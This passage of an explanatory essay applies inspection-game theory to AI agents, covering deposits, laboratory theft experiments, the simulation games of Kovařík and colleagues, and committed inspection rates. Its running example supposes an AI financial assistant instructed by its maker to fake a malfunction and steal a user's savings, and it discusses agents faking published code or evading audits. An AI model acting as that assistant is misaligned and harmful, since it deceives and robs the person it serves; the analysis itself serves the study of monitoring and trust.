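Wide differences in private costs do change the result. Suppose a check is equally likely to cost the buyer anything from 0 to 10 cents, depending on how busy its computers are, so the average is still 5. With *f* = 16, the buyer needs to check a fifth of jobs, and it picks those where a check costs less than about 2 cents. A 2-cent check breaks even when the seller cheats in 4% of jobs. With *f* = 36, the buyer needs to check only a tenth of jobs, each for less than about 1 cent, and the violation rate falls to 2%. The larger penalty halves cheating because the buyer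 drops its most expensive checks first. This calculation uses the example's payoffs and is not a published result. It suggests that Tsebelis's conclusion fits agents with steady checking costs much better than agents whose costs vary from job to job.

### Paying for inspections and for compliance

A reward for the inspector should change the inspectee's behaviour, just as a larger penalty changes the inspector's. Suppose the marketplace pays the buyer 50 cents for each violation the buyer exposes. This reward lowers the violation rate from 5/50 to 5/100, but the inspection rate stays at 20% because the seller's payoffs haven't changed.

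A reward for catching violations can have the opposite effect if the inspector commits to its rate before the seller chooses. Suppose a hired auditor pays 5 cents for a check and suffers only 10 cents of harm, perhaps to its rating, when it misses a violation. With no reward, it does best by committing to a rate just above 0.2, so that the seller complies and the auditor spends 1 cent per job. With a reward of 50 cents per violation caught, the auditor can instead commit to a rate just below 0.2. The seller then always cheats, and the auditor expects to gain 0.2 × 45 − 0.8 × 10 = 1 cent per job. The auditor prefers this to compliance, which earns it no rewards, so the reward raises the violation rate from 0 to 100%.

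Without commitment, the same reward would have cut violations from 50% to about 8%. The reversal happens only if the inspector moves first and profits from violations, which here means a reward above 40 cents. In general, the reward must exceed *L* times *f*/*g*. The buyer in the running example bears the full 50 cents of harm, so it would prefer a cheating seller only if it earned more than 200 cents per catch.

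*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses another problem, which arises when an authority pays an auditor for each violation it catches but cannot observe how hard the auditor monitors. Ten catches in a thousand jobs may come from thorough checks on mostly honest sellers or from sparse checks on dishonest ones. When two levels of monitoring produce the same count, the authority can induce only the lower one, unless the auditor cares strongly about stopping crime for its own sake. Raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can induce.

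Rewards can also go to inspectees that pass a check. If the buyer pays a seller 5 cents for passing, the seller has more to lose by cheating, and the inspection rate drops from 20% to 16%. But each check of an honest seller now costs the buyer 10 cents, so the buyer checks only if cheating is more common, and the violation rate rises from 10% to about 18%. If the marketplace pays the bonus instead, the violation rate stays at 10%, so the bonus, like a larger penalty, reduces inspections but not violations.

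### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction about penalties on 196 subjects in Leipzig. They earned money in a quiz and were then randomly assigned to be inspectors or inspectees. In each of 30 rounds, two inspectors and two inspectees formed a new group, and the inspectees could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to see one inspectee's decision and received 10 if it was a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. About half of the subjects started with the low penalty and the rest with the high one.

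In equilibrium, half of the inspectees steal under either penalty, but the larger penalty lowers the inspection rate from 83% to 20%. Rauhut and Junker report the observed rates as ranges covering the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Penalty of 6 points | Penalty of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, low penalty first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, high penalty first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
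| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, low penalty first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, high penalty first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was high, as Tsebelis would expect and Becker's model does not predict. But the drop was far smaller than the 63 percentage points predicted by the equilibrium. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), a conference presentation of the same experiment, reports regression estimates in which the high penalty lowered theft by 21 points and inspection by 15.

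The two departures from equilibrium are connected. At the observed inspection rates, a theft earned 1 to 2 points on average under the low penalty and lost 3 to 9 under the high one. Inspectees stole more often when theft was profitable, though many kept stealing at a loss. Inspectors responded less to incentives. Under the low penalty, checking was profitable on average at every theft rate in the table, yet inspectors checked only slightly more than half the time. Lower stakes may partly explain this, since a point was worth only 2 euro cents to an inspector and 10 to an inspectee.

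Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited. In their simulations, players who made no random errors matched the equilibrium averages, while players whose decisions were about half random came close to the human data. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, people may dislike stealing more when the experimenters attach a heavy penalty to it.

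Field evidence is harder to interpret. Rauhut and Junker cite some studies that find punishment has a deterrent effect and others that find none, including a 2003 review of sentence severity by Anthony Doob and Cheryl Webster whose title includes the phrase "accepting the null hypothesis." Tsebelis predicts that harsher sentences will have no effect on offending, but studies would also find no effect if offenders did not know what the sentences were.

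*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) later varied the inspectors' payoffs instead, in an experiment where 200 participants could again steal and inspect. Stronger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the equilibrium predicts, but also increased inspection, which it does not predict. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's, whereas the equilibrium predicts a response only to the other side's.

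### Deposits and exclusion among AI agents

Excluding a cheat from future business works like a larger deposit. If the seller expects ten more jobs at a profit of 2 cents each, exclusion adds 20 cents to its loss if caught and raises *f* from 16 to 36. If the buyer adjusts its checks to the cheating it finds, the theory again predicts half as many checks and the same amount of cheating. This prediction comes from the older theory, and no experiment with AI agents supports it.

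The effect of a larger penalty depends largely on how the buyer sets its inspection rate. If ordinary code checks 20% of jobs and nobody revises the figure, the seller faces Becker's fixed probability, and the larger penalty turns cheating from a break-even choice into an average loss of 4 cents. If the buyer's operator notices months of clean results and cuts the checking budget, the probability is no longer fixed and the seller has a reason to start cheating again. A marketplace that raises deposits could therefore require a minimum inspection rate, which is a form of commitment, or pay forfeited deposits to the buyers that check.

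Language models may also reason less strategically than Tsebelis assumes players do. The models in Foster's experiment often followed their own payoffs where the equilibrium strategy required ignoring them, much as Rauhut's subjects did. A seller run by such a model could cheat less when its operator tells it about a larger penalty, even if an optimising seller would not. But a model trained for many rounds against a buyer that relaxes its checks could lose this advantage by learning that cheating is rarely penalised.

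## Simulating a counterpart before deciding to trust it

Deposits and exclusion punish cheating after a deal, but an agent that simulates its counterpart first can decline the deal. Kovařík and colleagues developed the main theory of this case in the 2023 paper that introduced Alice and her AI financial assistant. They study whether the option to simulate leads to cooperation when simulation uses the simulator's resources, and whether the option can make the players worse off.

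### Adding one action to a game

The theory starts from any two-player game with a finite number of actions and gives the first player one more action, simulating the other player. If she simulates, she learns which action the other player has chosen and plays her best response to it. She receives her payoff from that response minus *c*, the deduction for simulating, and the other player receives its own payoff from the same two actions.

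This definition makes some strong assumptions. Only one player can simulate, and the simulation is always right, even about the results of the other program's random draws. The simulated program cannot react to being simulated. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise requires a simulation to be indistinguishable from reality. The simulator also never punishes the other program when doing so would leave her worse off. If going ahead with the deal is her best response to what she learns, she goes ahead.

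### Alice and Bobble

Alice's $100,000 earns no interest in the bank. The assistant, made by the company Bobble, could use it to make a $50,000 profit, which the two would split evenly. But Bobble could have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000 instead. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first. Her third option is the $7,000 test.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
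|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Bobble earns more by defecting if there is any chance that Alice will trust it, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. An honest deal would have paid each of them $25,000.

Simulation makes a deal possible, but Bobble still won't always be honest. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. She could then save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, but that would give Bobble a reason to steal. Both therefore have to randomise, as in the inspection game.

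Suppose Alice simulates with probability *p* and otherwise trusts Bobble. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 either way. Defecting earns it 150 if Alice doesn't simulate and nothing if she does. Bobble is indifferent when

150(1 − *p*) = 25, so *p* = 5/6.

Now suppose Bobble defects with probability *q*. Trusting pays Alice 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average, and simulating pays her 25(1 − *q*) − 7. She is indifferent when

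100*q* = 7, so *q* = 0.07.

Alice's expected payoff is then 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. If 1,000 savers like Alice faced 1,000 companies like Bobble, about 833 of them would pay for a test and 70 of the companies would plan a theft. The tests would expose about 58 of the planned thefts, and the other 12 would succeed.

Alice's payoff is $8,750 less than the $25,000 she would get from an honest deal with no tests. The tests account for $5,833 of that difference. The rest comes equally from thefts that succeed and deals she has to turn down because a test exposed a planned theft.

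### The equilibrium without trust

There is also an equilibrium in which Alice walks out without simulating because she expects Bobble to defect. For this to hold, Bobble must be so likely to defect that a simulation isn't worth its cost. Simulating leads to a deal worth 25 with probability 1 − *q*, so walking out is best only if 25(1 − *q*) is at most 7, which means that Bobble defects at least 72% of the time. Without the option to simulate, a defection rate of 20% would be enough to keep Alice away.

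The cheaper the test, the more often Bobble must defect for this equilibrium to hold. If the test cost $700, Alice would walk out only if Bobble defected at least 97.2% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation is added only if simulating costs at least as much as the information would be worth in that equilibrium.

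Their theory does not predict which of the two equilibria the players will reach, but the payoffs suggest a way out of the bad one. As long as Alice always walks out, Bobble earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no firm reason to defect. Suppose she occasionally tests it or trusts it blindly instead. Defecting gains Bobble 125 when she trusts it blindly and loses it 25 when she tests it, so cooperation pays better if she tests more than five times as often as she trusts blindly. Savers who are known to test almost every time they consider a deal could therefore move the market towards honest service.

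### Refusal as a penalty

The trust equilibrium has the same rates as the inspection game. Subtracting 25 from Alice's payoffs when Bobble cooperates doesn't change her choice between trusting and simulating, because it lowers both payoffs equally. Subtracting 25 from all of Bobble's payoffs doesn't change its choice either. If Alice can only trust or simulate, these subtractions give the inspection table with *c* = 7, *L* = 100, *g* = 125 and *f* = 25.

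| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice simulates | −7, 0 | −7, −25 |
| Alice trusts | 0, 0 | −100, 125 |

The formulas of the single-round game then give the same answers. The inspection rate is *g*/(*g* + *f*) = 125/150 = 5/6, and the violation rate is *c*/*L* = 7/100. The harm *L* is 100, not 125, because a test that exposes a planned theft saves Alice's $100,000 but cannot recover the $25,000 she would have earned from an honest assistant. Kovařík and colleagues do not compare their payoffs with those of the older theory.

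Alice has to check far more often than the buyer of computations, who checked one job in five. This is because Bobble's loss is only a fifth of its gain, while the seller's loss was four times its gain. If Bobble also had to forfeit a $100,000 deposit to a marketplace after failing a test, *f* would rise to 125 and the inspection rate would fall to one half, while the violation rate would stay at 7%. But the marketplace would have to accept a sandbox run as proof of what the assistant was going to do.

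Refusal costs Bobble the same $25,000 whatever it was planning, whereas a fine can grow with the offence. Suppose Bobble could also plan a smaller theft that would earn it $55,000 and leave Alice $5,000 worse off than walking out. Alice could deter this by testing about 55% of the time (30/55). Deterring the larger theft still requires testing 5/6 of the time, which also deters the smaller one. Kovařík and colleagues derive a general version of this result for cheap simulation. When the simulated player can deviate from cooperation in several ways, the simulation rate depends on the deviation with the highest ratio of gain if undetected to loss if detected (*g*/*f* in the notation of inspection games). If refusal is the only penalty, *f* is the same for every violation that leads to refusal, so the most profitable one sets the rate.

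Refusal also fails to deter violations that are too small to be worth refusing over. To extend the example, suppose Bobble could secretly skim $20,000 from Alice's share of the profit, leaving her $5,000 and keeping $45,000. A test would expose this, but Alice would still hire the assistant because $5,000 is better than nothing. Bobble would therefore never choose the even split. But $5,000 would be too little to pay for the $7,000 tests against outright theft, so Alice would walk out and both sides would lose the deal. Bobble would benefit from giving up the option to skim, for instance by having the bank pay out the two shares automatically.

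### How much a test can cost

In the trust equilibrium, Bobble defects with probability *c*/100, so Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 1.25*c*. This payoff falls to zero when *c* is 20, or $20,000. Above that, she does better by walking out, and simulation no longer supports trust.

The limit comes from what the information is worth to Alice. If Bobble's defection rate *q* is below 0.2, she would have hired it without a test, and the test is worth 100*q* because it spares her a possible theft. If *q* is above 0.2, she would have left without hiring it, and the test is worth 25(1 − *q*) because it might reveal an honest assistant. The two values are equal when *q* is 0.2, where the test is worth its maximum of 20.

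In general, if an honest deal is worth *v* to the inspector and she loses *L* from an uncaught violation, both compared with walking out, the highest cost at which simulation supports trust is *vL*/(*v* + *L*). For Alice, this is 25 × 100/125 = 20. The formula does not appear in the paper but follows from the inspector's indifference condition. The limit is always below *v*, so simulation cannot support trust if it costs the inspector more than an honest deal is worth to her, however large her possible loss.

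Bobble's payoffs do not appear in the formula, but Bobble can help pay for the test. In a 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues mention that a player who wants to be trusted might make his robot easier to understand or subsidise the simulation. Suppose the test costs $30,000 and Bobble pays $12,000 of it whatever the result. Alice then pays $18,000, which is below the limit. She again tests 5/6 of the time, and her expected payoff is $2,500. Bobble pays an average of $10,000 in subsidies and keeps $15,000. Without the subsidy, both would get nothing.

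### Why cheaper tests do not mean more tests

The table shows how the trust equilibrium changes with the cost of a test.

| Cost of a test | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's expected payoff | Bobble's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 83% | 0.7% | $24,125 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 83% | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

When tests get cheaper, Alice tests at the same rate and Bobble defects less, just as a cheaper re-check lowered the seller's violation rate and left the buyer's inspection rate at 20%.

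Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every finite two-player game. The equilibria can change abruptly at a finite number of simulation costs, called breakpoints. Between two breakpoints, any equilibrium can be extended so that the simulator's strategy stays constant while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. The breakpoint for the trust equilibrium is $20,000, so cutting the price from $30,000 to $15,000 increases testing from never to five times in six, but cutting it further to $700 does not increase testing again.

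The proof rests on the value of information, which is how much more the simulator would expect to gain if she could see the other player's action before choosing her own. When Bobble defects 7% of the time, Alice would expect 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 if she could see its choice for free, and 16.25 if she had to choose blindly. The difference is 7, which equals the cost of the test. She would always simulate if the difference were larger than the cost, and never if it were smaller. So whenever a player simulates sometimes but not always, the simulated player must be unpredictable enough for the information to be worth the cost of simulating.

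As long as a test costs less than the breakpoint, making it cheaper benefits only Alice. Bobble earns $25,000 whether a test costs $700 or $15,000, so it has no reason to pay to make its assistant easier to examine, except perhaps to draw Alice away from the equilibrium in which she walks out. A company whose assistant is too expensive to test has much more to gain from making tests cheaper.

If somebody paid Alice to simulate, making *c* negative, she would always simulate. Bobble would then cooperate, because it would know that she would see its choice. Even a tiny payment would remove the equilibrium in which she walks out. Game theorists call a player in Bobble's position a Stackelberg leader, because it commits to an action and the other player responds. Inspector leadership gives the advantage of committing first to the inspector instead.

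### When simulation helps both sides

The trust game belongs to a class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium if the second player could credibly commit to a single action. The second player would gladly promise to cooperate and the first would gladly accept, so the only obstacle is that the promise isn't believable.

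They prove in Theorem 5 that if the deduction from the first player's payoff for simulating is small enough, every such game has an equilibrium in which the first player sometimes simulates and both players are strictly better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. The theorem excludes games in which the first player has several equally good responses that the second player values differently. The proof builds the equilibrium as for Alice and Bobble. The second player mostly takes the action it would have liked to promise but sometimes deviates, while the first player mixes between trusting and simulating. As the deduction approaches zero, so does the deviation rate, and both players' payoffs approach what they would get if the second player made that promise and kept it.

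The theorem guarantees that a better equilibrium exists, but agents could still end up in a worse one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that simulation can in theory reduce the losses caused by mistrust, but that researchers have not yet studied it among real-world strategic agents.

### When simulation does harm

Simulation helps only the simulator if the players' interests are directly opposed. Kovařík and colleagues use a guessing game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1, and otherwise the first pays the second 1. With ten numbers, the second player wins nine times out of ten and earns 0.8 on average. If the first player can pay 0.5 to simulate the second and learn the number, she always does so and wins. The second player then loses 1 every time, and the first nets 0.5. Kovařík and colleagues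 prove that in any zero-sum game, whatever simulation costs, the simulator never does worse than in the original game and the simulated player never does better.

Haggling over a price resembles this game because each cent one side gains comes from the other. If a buyer could simulate a seller's negotiating program, it could find the lowest price the program would accept and offer that. A seller may therefore want to show buyers the code that does the work and hide the code that negotiates.

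In the commitment game, only the first player, who chooses the row, can simulate the other player. Having this option makes the first player worse off.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for the second player whatever the first does, so the first plays Down and gets 2. If the first player always simulates, the second player knows that Left will lead to Down, which gives it 1, and that Right will lead to Up, which gives it 2. So it plays Right, and the first player gets only 1.

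It is hard for the first player to keep refusing to simulate when simulation is free, because simulating does as well as Down if the second player chooses Left and better if the second player chooses Right by mistake. A first player who allows for mistakes will therefore simulate, and the second player can exploit that. The original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it is not robust to even a small chance of a mistake. If simulating adds a small bonus to her payoff, the equilibrium no longer exists.

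The game of Chicken shows the same danger. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver always observes the other's choice before acting, her opponent can commit to driving straight and leave her to swerve. Kovařík and colleagues point out that subsidised simulation removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator in such games. It also removes the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both drivers, so the simulator may still gain if they would otherwise have played that one.

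Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of the paper's examples, one player proposes a startup that would earn each of them 100. If the second player agrees, he puts the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password, which the first player can try to guess. A correct guess gives her 200 and him −10, while a wrong one sends her to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try, and the startup goes ahead.

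She will simulate his choice of password if doing so costs less than the 100 she would gain by stealing. He expects this and turns the startup down, and both lose 100. Cooperation here depends on one player being able to keep a secret, which simulation prevents. AI agents often hold access keys, payment details and their owners' instructions, so anyone with a full copy of an agent could learn far more than whether it plans to keep a deal.

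The best cost of simulation can even lie between free and prohibitive. Suppose Bob can choose between the startup and a rigged guessing game in which Alice almost certainly loses 150 to him, and either of them can walk out. If simulation is impossible, Bob would choose the rigged game, so Alice walks out. If simulation is free, Alice would win the rigged game and steal from the startup, so Bob walks out. If simulation costs 101, it isn't worth simulating Bob to steal from the startup, because stealing gains Alice only 100. It is still worth simulating him to expose the rigged game, because that turns a loss of 150 into a gain of 150.

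In the resulting equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob chooses the startup more than 99% of the time. Alice's expected payoff is close to 100, while Bob's is 75 because she steals from the startup when she has paid to simulate. For real agents, a sandbox could have a similar effect if it let a counterpart easily test whether an agent would steal, while keeping secrets such as the agent's passwords hard to learn.

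### Finding the equilibria

Simulation can help or harm, so a designer would want to work out its effect before allowing it. Kovařík and colleagues show that this is hard in general but easy in a large class of games, those with generic payoffs, which in practice means that no two payoffs or ratios of payoffs are equal. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly, each player in such a game mixes between at most two actions in any equilibrium, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of action pairs. This shortcut isn't available in ordinary games. For example, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2008 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives a particular player more than a given amount.

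But exact ties are common. In Alice's game, both players get zero if she walks out, whatever Bobble has planned, and similar ties arise in any game that one player can end early. When ties are allowed, a simulation game can be as hard to solve as any other game, and it is computationally hard to decide whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the existing ones. The number of breakpoints can also grow exponentially. If two people are trying to meet at one of *n* cafés and one can simulate the other, there can be at least 2ⁿ simulation costs at which the equilibria change. The trust game is small enough to solve by hand, but a marketplace with hundreds of possible contracts may not be.

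### Cheaper code analysis

AI is making software easier to examine. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has a stated property, used to take experts years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

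Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected that if verification became vastly cheaper, people could afford to verify much more software. This reasoning is right for honest mistakes, which most bugs are. Their number doesn't depend on how often anyone checks, so the finding that cheaper tests don't lead to more testing doesn't apply to them. For instance, the buyer who faced a 3% rate of accidental errors never checked when a test cost 5 cents but would always check at 1 cent.

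Cheaper tests can also increase checking on strategic counterparts by making new deals possible. Alice's limit of $20,000 is a fifth of her savings. If all the payoffs grow in proportion to the amount invested, a $7,000 test supports trust only for savers with more than $35,000, while a $700 test supports it for anyone with more than $3,500. The theory therefore predicts more tests in total, because more people can use the assistant, but no increase in the share of deals that each saver tests. Savers who could already afford the test would benefit from fewer thefts. These predictions extend the theory to falling verification costs, and no one has measured these effects in a market of AI agents.

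Claude's proofs answer a narrower question than Alice's. They apply to single-threaded programs in a model of one type of computer, and, as EconoTimes notes, they do not rule out other bugs. An assistant could steal her savings without crashing or misusing memory. The weights of a neural network may also determine much of its behaviour, and it is far harder to prove things about them than about conventional code.

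Alice would also have to state exactly what she wanted to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying what a program should do and choosing the right assumptions. The *c* in the inspection formulas includes this work. "Never transfers money to an account outside this list" is easy to state and could become very easy to prove. "Invests in Alice's interest" is much harder to state, so *c* may fall far more slowly for it. The theory then predicts that outright theft will become rare before subtler disloyalty does.

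Easier analysis also helps a counterpart that wants to steal. In the startup example, cooperation breaks down once the cost of learning the password falls below 100. As tools for reading code improve, an agent that shares its code to earn trust therefore has more reason to leave out passwords and keys.

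## Committing to an inspection rate in advance

In the single-round game, the buyer of computations loses an average of 5 cents per purchase: 1 cent pays for checks, and 4 cents are lost to cheating that the buyer misses. If the buyer can bind itself to an inspection rate before the seller chooses whether to cheat, it loses only the 1 cent for checks. Maschler proposed this approach, known as inspector leadership, in 1966.

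### The same rate without the cheating

Suppose the buyer commits to checking 21% of jobs, and the seller knows it. Cheating then earns the seller 0.79 × 4 − 0.21 × 16 = −0.2 cents on average, so the seller complies every time, and the buyer pays 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 cents per purchase for checking. At 19%, cheating would earn the seller 0.2 cents on average, so the seller would cheat every time and the buyer would lose more than 41 cents per purchase. The buyer's best commitment is therefore the deterrence threshold of 20%, or slightly above it.

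The buyer was already checking at this rate, so all of its savings come from the seller no longer cheating. The seller earns the same as before, because cheating had never paid it more than honest work.

Von Stengel proves that in any game with two actions per player and the same circular best responses, an inspector who commits to its equilibrium rate from the game without commitment is strictly better off, while the inspectee complies with certainty and gets the same payoff as before. The proof also requires that the inspector prefer compliance to violation when it inspects at that rate. The buyer meets this condition because a violation can only hurt it. An auditor who earns a 50-cent reward for each catch may not, so it could prefer to commit to a rate slightly too low to deter violations.

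At exactly 20%, the seller is indifferent between complying and cheating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the action that was better for the inspector. Later authors derived this from subgame perfection, which requires the seller to respond optimally to every rate the buyer might announce. Suppose the seller cheated in even 1% of jobs at a rate of 20%. The buyer would then do better at 20.1%, where the seller complies, and better still at 20.01%. It could always improve by moving closer to 20%, so it would have no best rate and there would be no equilibrium. In equilibrium, the seller must therefore comply fully at 20%.

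In practice the buyer would want a wider margin, since it has to estimate the seller's payoffs. If the seller has found a model that costs 2 cents to run, the seller gains 6 cents from cheating and loses 14 if caught, so the threshold is 30%. A buyer committed to 21% would lose about 41 cents per purchase. Committing to 35% would cost the buyer 1.75 cents, far less than the 5 cents it loses without commitment.

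### Larger penalties help the buyer again

When the buyer could not commit to an inspection rate in advance, raising the seller's deposit from 10 cents to 30 halved the number of checks but left the buyer no better off. A buyer that can commit keeps what it saves by checking less.

| | Deposit 10 cents (*f* = 16) | Deposit 30 cents (*f* = 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate, with or without commitment | 20% | 10% |
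| Violation rate without commitment | 10% | 10% |
| Violation rate with commitment | 0% | 0% |
| Buyer's cost per purchase without commitment | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Buyer's cost per purchase with commitment | about 1 cent | about 0.5 cents |

If the buyer commits to an inspection rate, its cost is *c* × *g*/(*g* + *f*), which approaches zero as *f* grows. Becker's argument for rare checks and heavy penalties therefore works for an inspector that can commit. Tsebelis objected that enforcers inspect less when penalties rise, but a binding rate prevents them from inspecting too little.

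With commitment, making checks cheaper doesn't reduce cheating, as it did without commitment, because there is already none. A hundredfold cut in the cost of a check only lowers the buyer's cost from 1 cent per purchase to 0.01 cents.

### Alice commits to testing

Alice, the saver who can test Bobble's AI assistant for $7,000, gains from commitment in the same way. Suppose she commits to testing just over 5/6 of the time and trusting the assistant otherwise. Stealing would then earn Bobble slightly less than the $25,000 it gets from honest service, so it always cooperates. On average, Alice earns $25,000 minus $5,833 for tests, or about $19,167, compared with $16,250 when she could not commit.

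Commitment also removes the equilibrium in which Alice walks out because she expects theft. Once Bobble knows that she will either test or trust, and how often she will do each, it strictly prefers to cooperate.

Commitment also makes more expensive tests worthwhile. Without it, testing could not support trust if a test cost more than $20,000. With it, Bobble is honest in every deal and Alice pays for a test in only five deals out of six, so she comes out ahead as long as 5/6 of the cost is below the $25,000 an honest deal is worth to her. This allows tests of up to $30,000, which is more than the deal is worth. These figures come from applying von Stengel's reasoning to the game of Kovařík and colleagues, who do not let the simulator commit. They describe simulation as paying for the other player to make a commitment, since Bobble has to settle on a program before Alice examines it.

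### The temptation to skip the checks

Once the seller complies, every check the random draw calls for is wasted, and the buyer could save 5 cents by skipping it. Alice could save $7,000 by skipping one of hers. Von Stengel notes that an inspector who cannot commit would not inspect an inspectee who is behaving legally. A seller who foresees this will cheat, and the players return to the equilibrium in which the buyer loses 5 cents per purchase.

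The buyer should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 cents per purchase to make its commitment believable. For Alice, the limit is about $2,900 per deal.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, report that various international safeguards systems use inspector leadership. In their model, the inspector first announces which measurements will make him raise an alarm, and the inspectee then decides whether to divert material. The model assumes that neither side can change its plan afterwards, which makes the inspector's commitment credible by definition. An AI agent buying computing from a stranger would need some mechanism to make its commitment credible.

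### What could make an agent's commitment credible

A software agent could publish its inspection code so that a seller can read the rate, but the agent could also fake the code or change it later, just as a simulated player can. Even if the code is genuine, the buyer's operator might cut the agent's computing budget. The promise is stronger if the code runs somewhere the buyer cannot stop it, such as on the marketplace's servers.

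The seller also needs evidence about the random draws. Von Stengel's inspector uses a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose probability others can verify. He suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomisation device. A marketplace could publish a random number between 0 and 1 after each delivery and require a check if the number is below 0.2. The seller could not predict the number, and the buyer could not lie about it to avoid a required check.

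A public draw proves which jobs the buyer should have checked, but not that it checked them. If the seller is honest, re-running a job gives the same output the seller delivered, so a lazy buyer could copy that output instead of re-running the job. To prevent this, the marketplace could make the draw as soon as the seller submits its work, and withhold the seller's output on the selected jobs until the buyer has submitted its own.

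The buyer can also hire a third-party auditor and pay it in advance. The buyer then saves nothing by skipping a check, but the auditor can keep the fee and do no work. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that holds the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the results, and shows when such a contract can work.

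A marketplace could use the inspection formulas to keep an auditor working. An auditor will check only if it expects to find violations often enough, and honest sellers commit none. The marketplace could secretly plant bad results in 2% of the jobs it assigns to the auditor, warn the buyers not to use them, and fine the auditor for each one it passes. If a check costs the auditor 5 cents, any fine above 5/0.02 = 250 cents makes checking worthwhile. The planted results replace the real violations that give an inspector a reason to check in the equilibrium without commitment.

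A buyer can also point to its record. If it checks 20% of jobs, a log of 100 purchases will usually show between 12 and 28 checks, while a buyer that checks only 5% will rarely reach 10. But distinguishing 20% from 18% would take a log of well over 1,000 purchases, and at 18% sellers already profit from cheating. A record therefore supports a claimed rate better when that rate is well above the threshold. Whether a buyer cares enough about its reputation to keep checking depends on how often it deals with sellers who can see the record.

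### When the seller has to pay to read the buyer's code

Suppose the buyer has published genuine code, but reading it takes the seller a little computing time. The seller is then in the position of an inspector. It could profit by cheating if the buyer checked less often than promised, and it has to decide whether to spend that time finding out.

A commitment can fail if the other side faces even a small cost to read it. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower faces a small cost to observe the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were unobservable. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) similarly finds that even slight errors in observing the first mover's choice eliminate the advantage of moving first. A seller who is certain that the buyer has chosen 20% would dismiss a scan that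 reported 5% as faulty, so the buyer would have no reason to stay at 20%.

The running example shows how a reading cost has this effect. A buyer who can choose any rate will lower it to exactly 20%, because a seller who reads the code still complies at that rate. But the seller does just as well by cheating as by complying at 20%, and better by cheating at any lower rate. It can therefore cheat without reading the code and do at least as well as if it had read it. No seller will pay to read the code, so publishing it has no effect, and the buyer again loses 5 cents per purchase.

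Commitment still works if the buyer can't fine-tune its rate. Suppose the marketplace offers only two standard programs, one that checks 25% of jobs and one that never checks, and the seller must pay 0.2 cents to read the buyer's program. Cheating without reading it is now risky, because the seller loses an average of 1 cent if the buyer is running the 25% program. In equilibrium, the seller reads the program in 1 in 40 purchases and otherwise complies without reading it. The buyer runs the 25% program in 95% of purchases.

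Each side's rate makes the other side indifferent. Running the program that never checks saves the buyer 1.25 cents but costs the buyer 50 cents if the seller reads the program and cheats, so the buyer is indifferent when the seller reads 1.25/50 = 2.5% of the time. Reading costs the seller 0.2 cents and earns it 4 cents when it finds that the buyer isn't checking, so the seller is indifferent when the buyer runs the never-check program 0.2/4 = 5% of the time. The buyer's average loss is 1.25 cents, close to the 1 cent it would pay if the seller could read its code for free. This result holds as long as reading costs less than 0.8 cents. It is derived from the example's payoffs and is not a published theorem, but it suggests that marketplaces should offer a few standard inspection rates with a margin above the threshold.

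Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes, but costly ones less often. Commitment loses its value only if the seller is certain of the buyer's choice without looking. A seller that thinks the buyer might have set its inspection rate carelessly has a reason to read the code.

### Committed audits of many applicants

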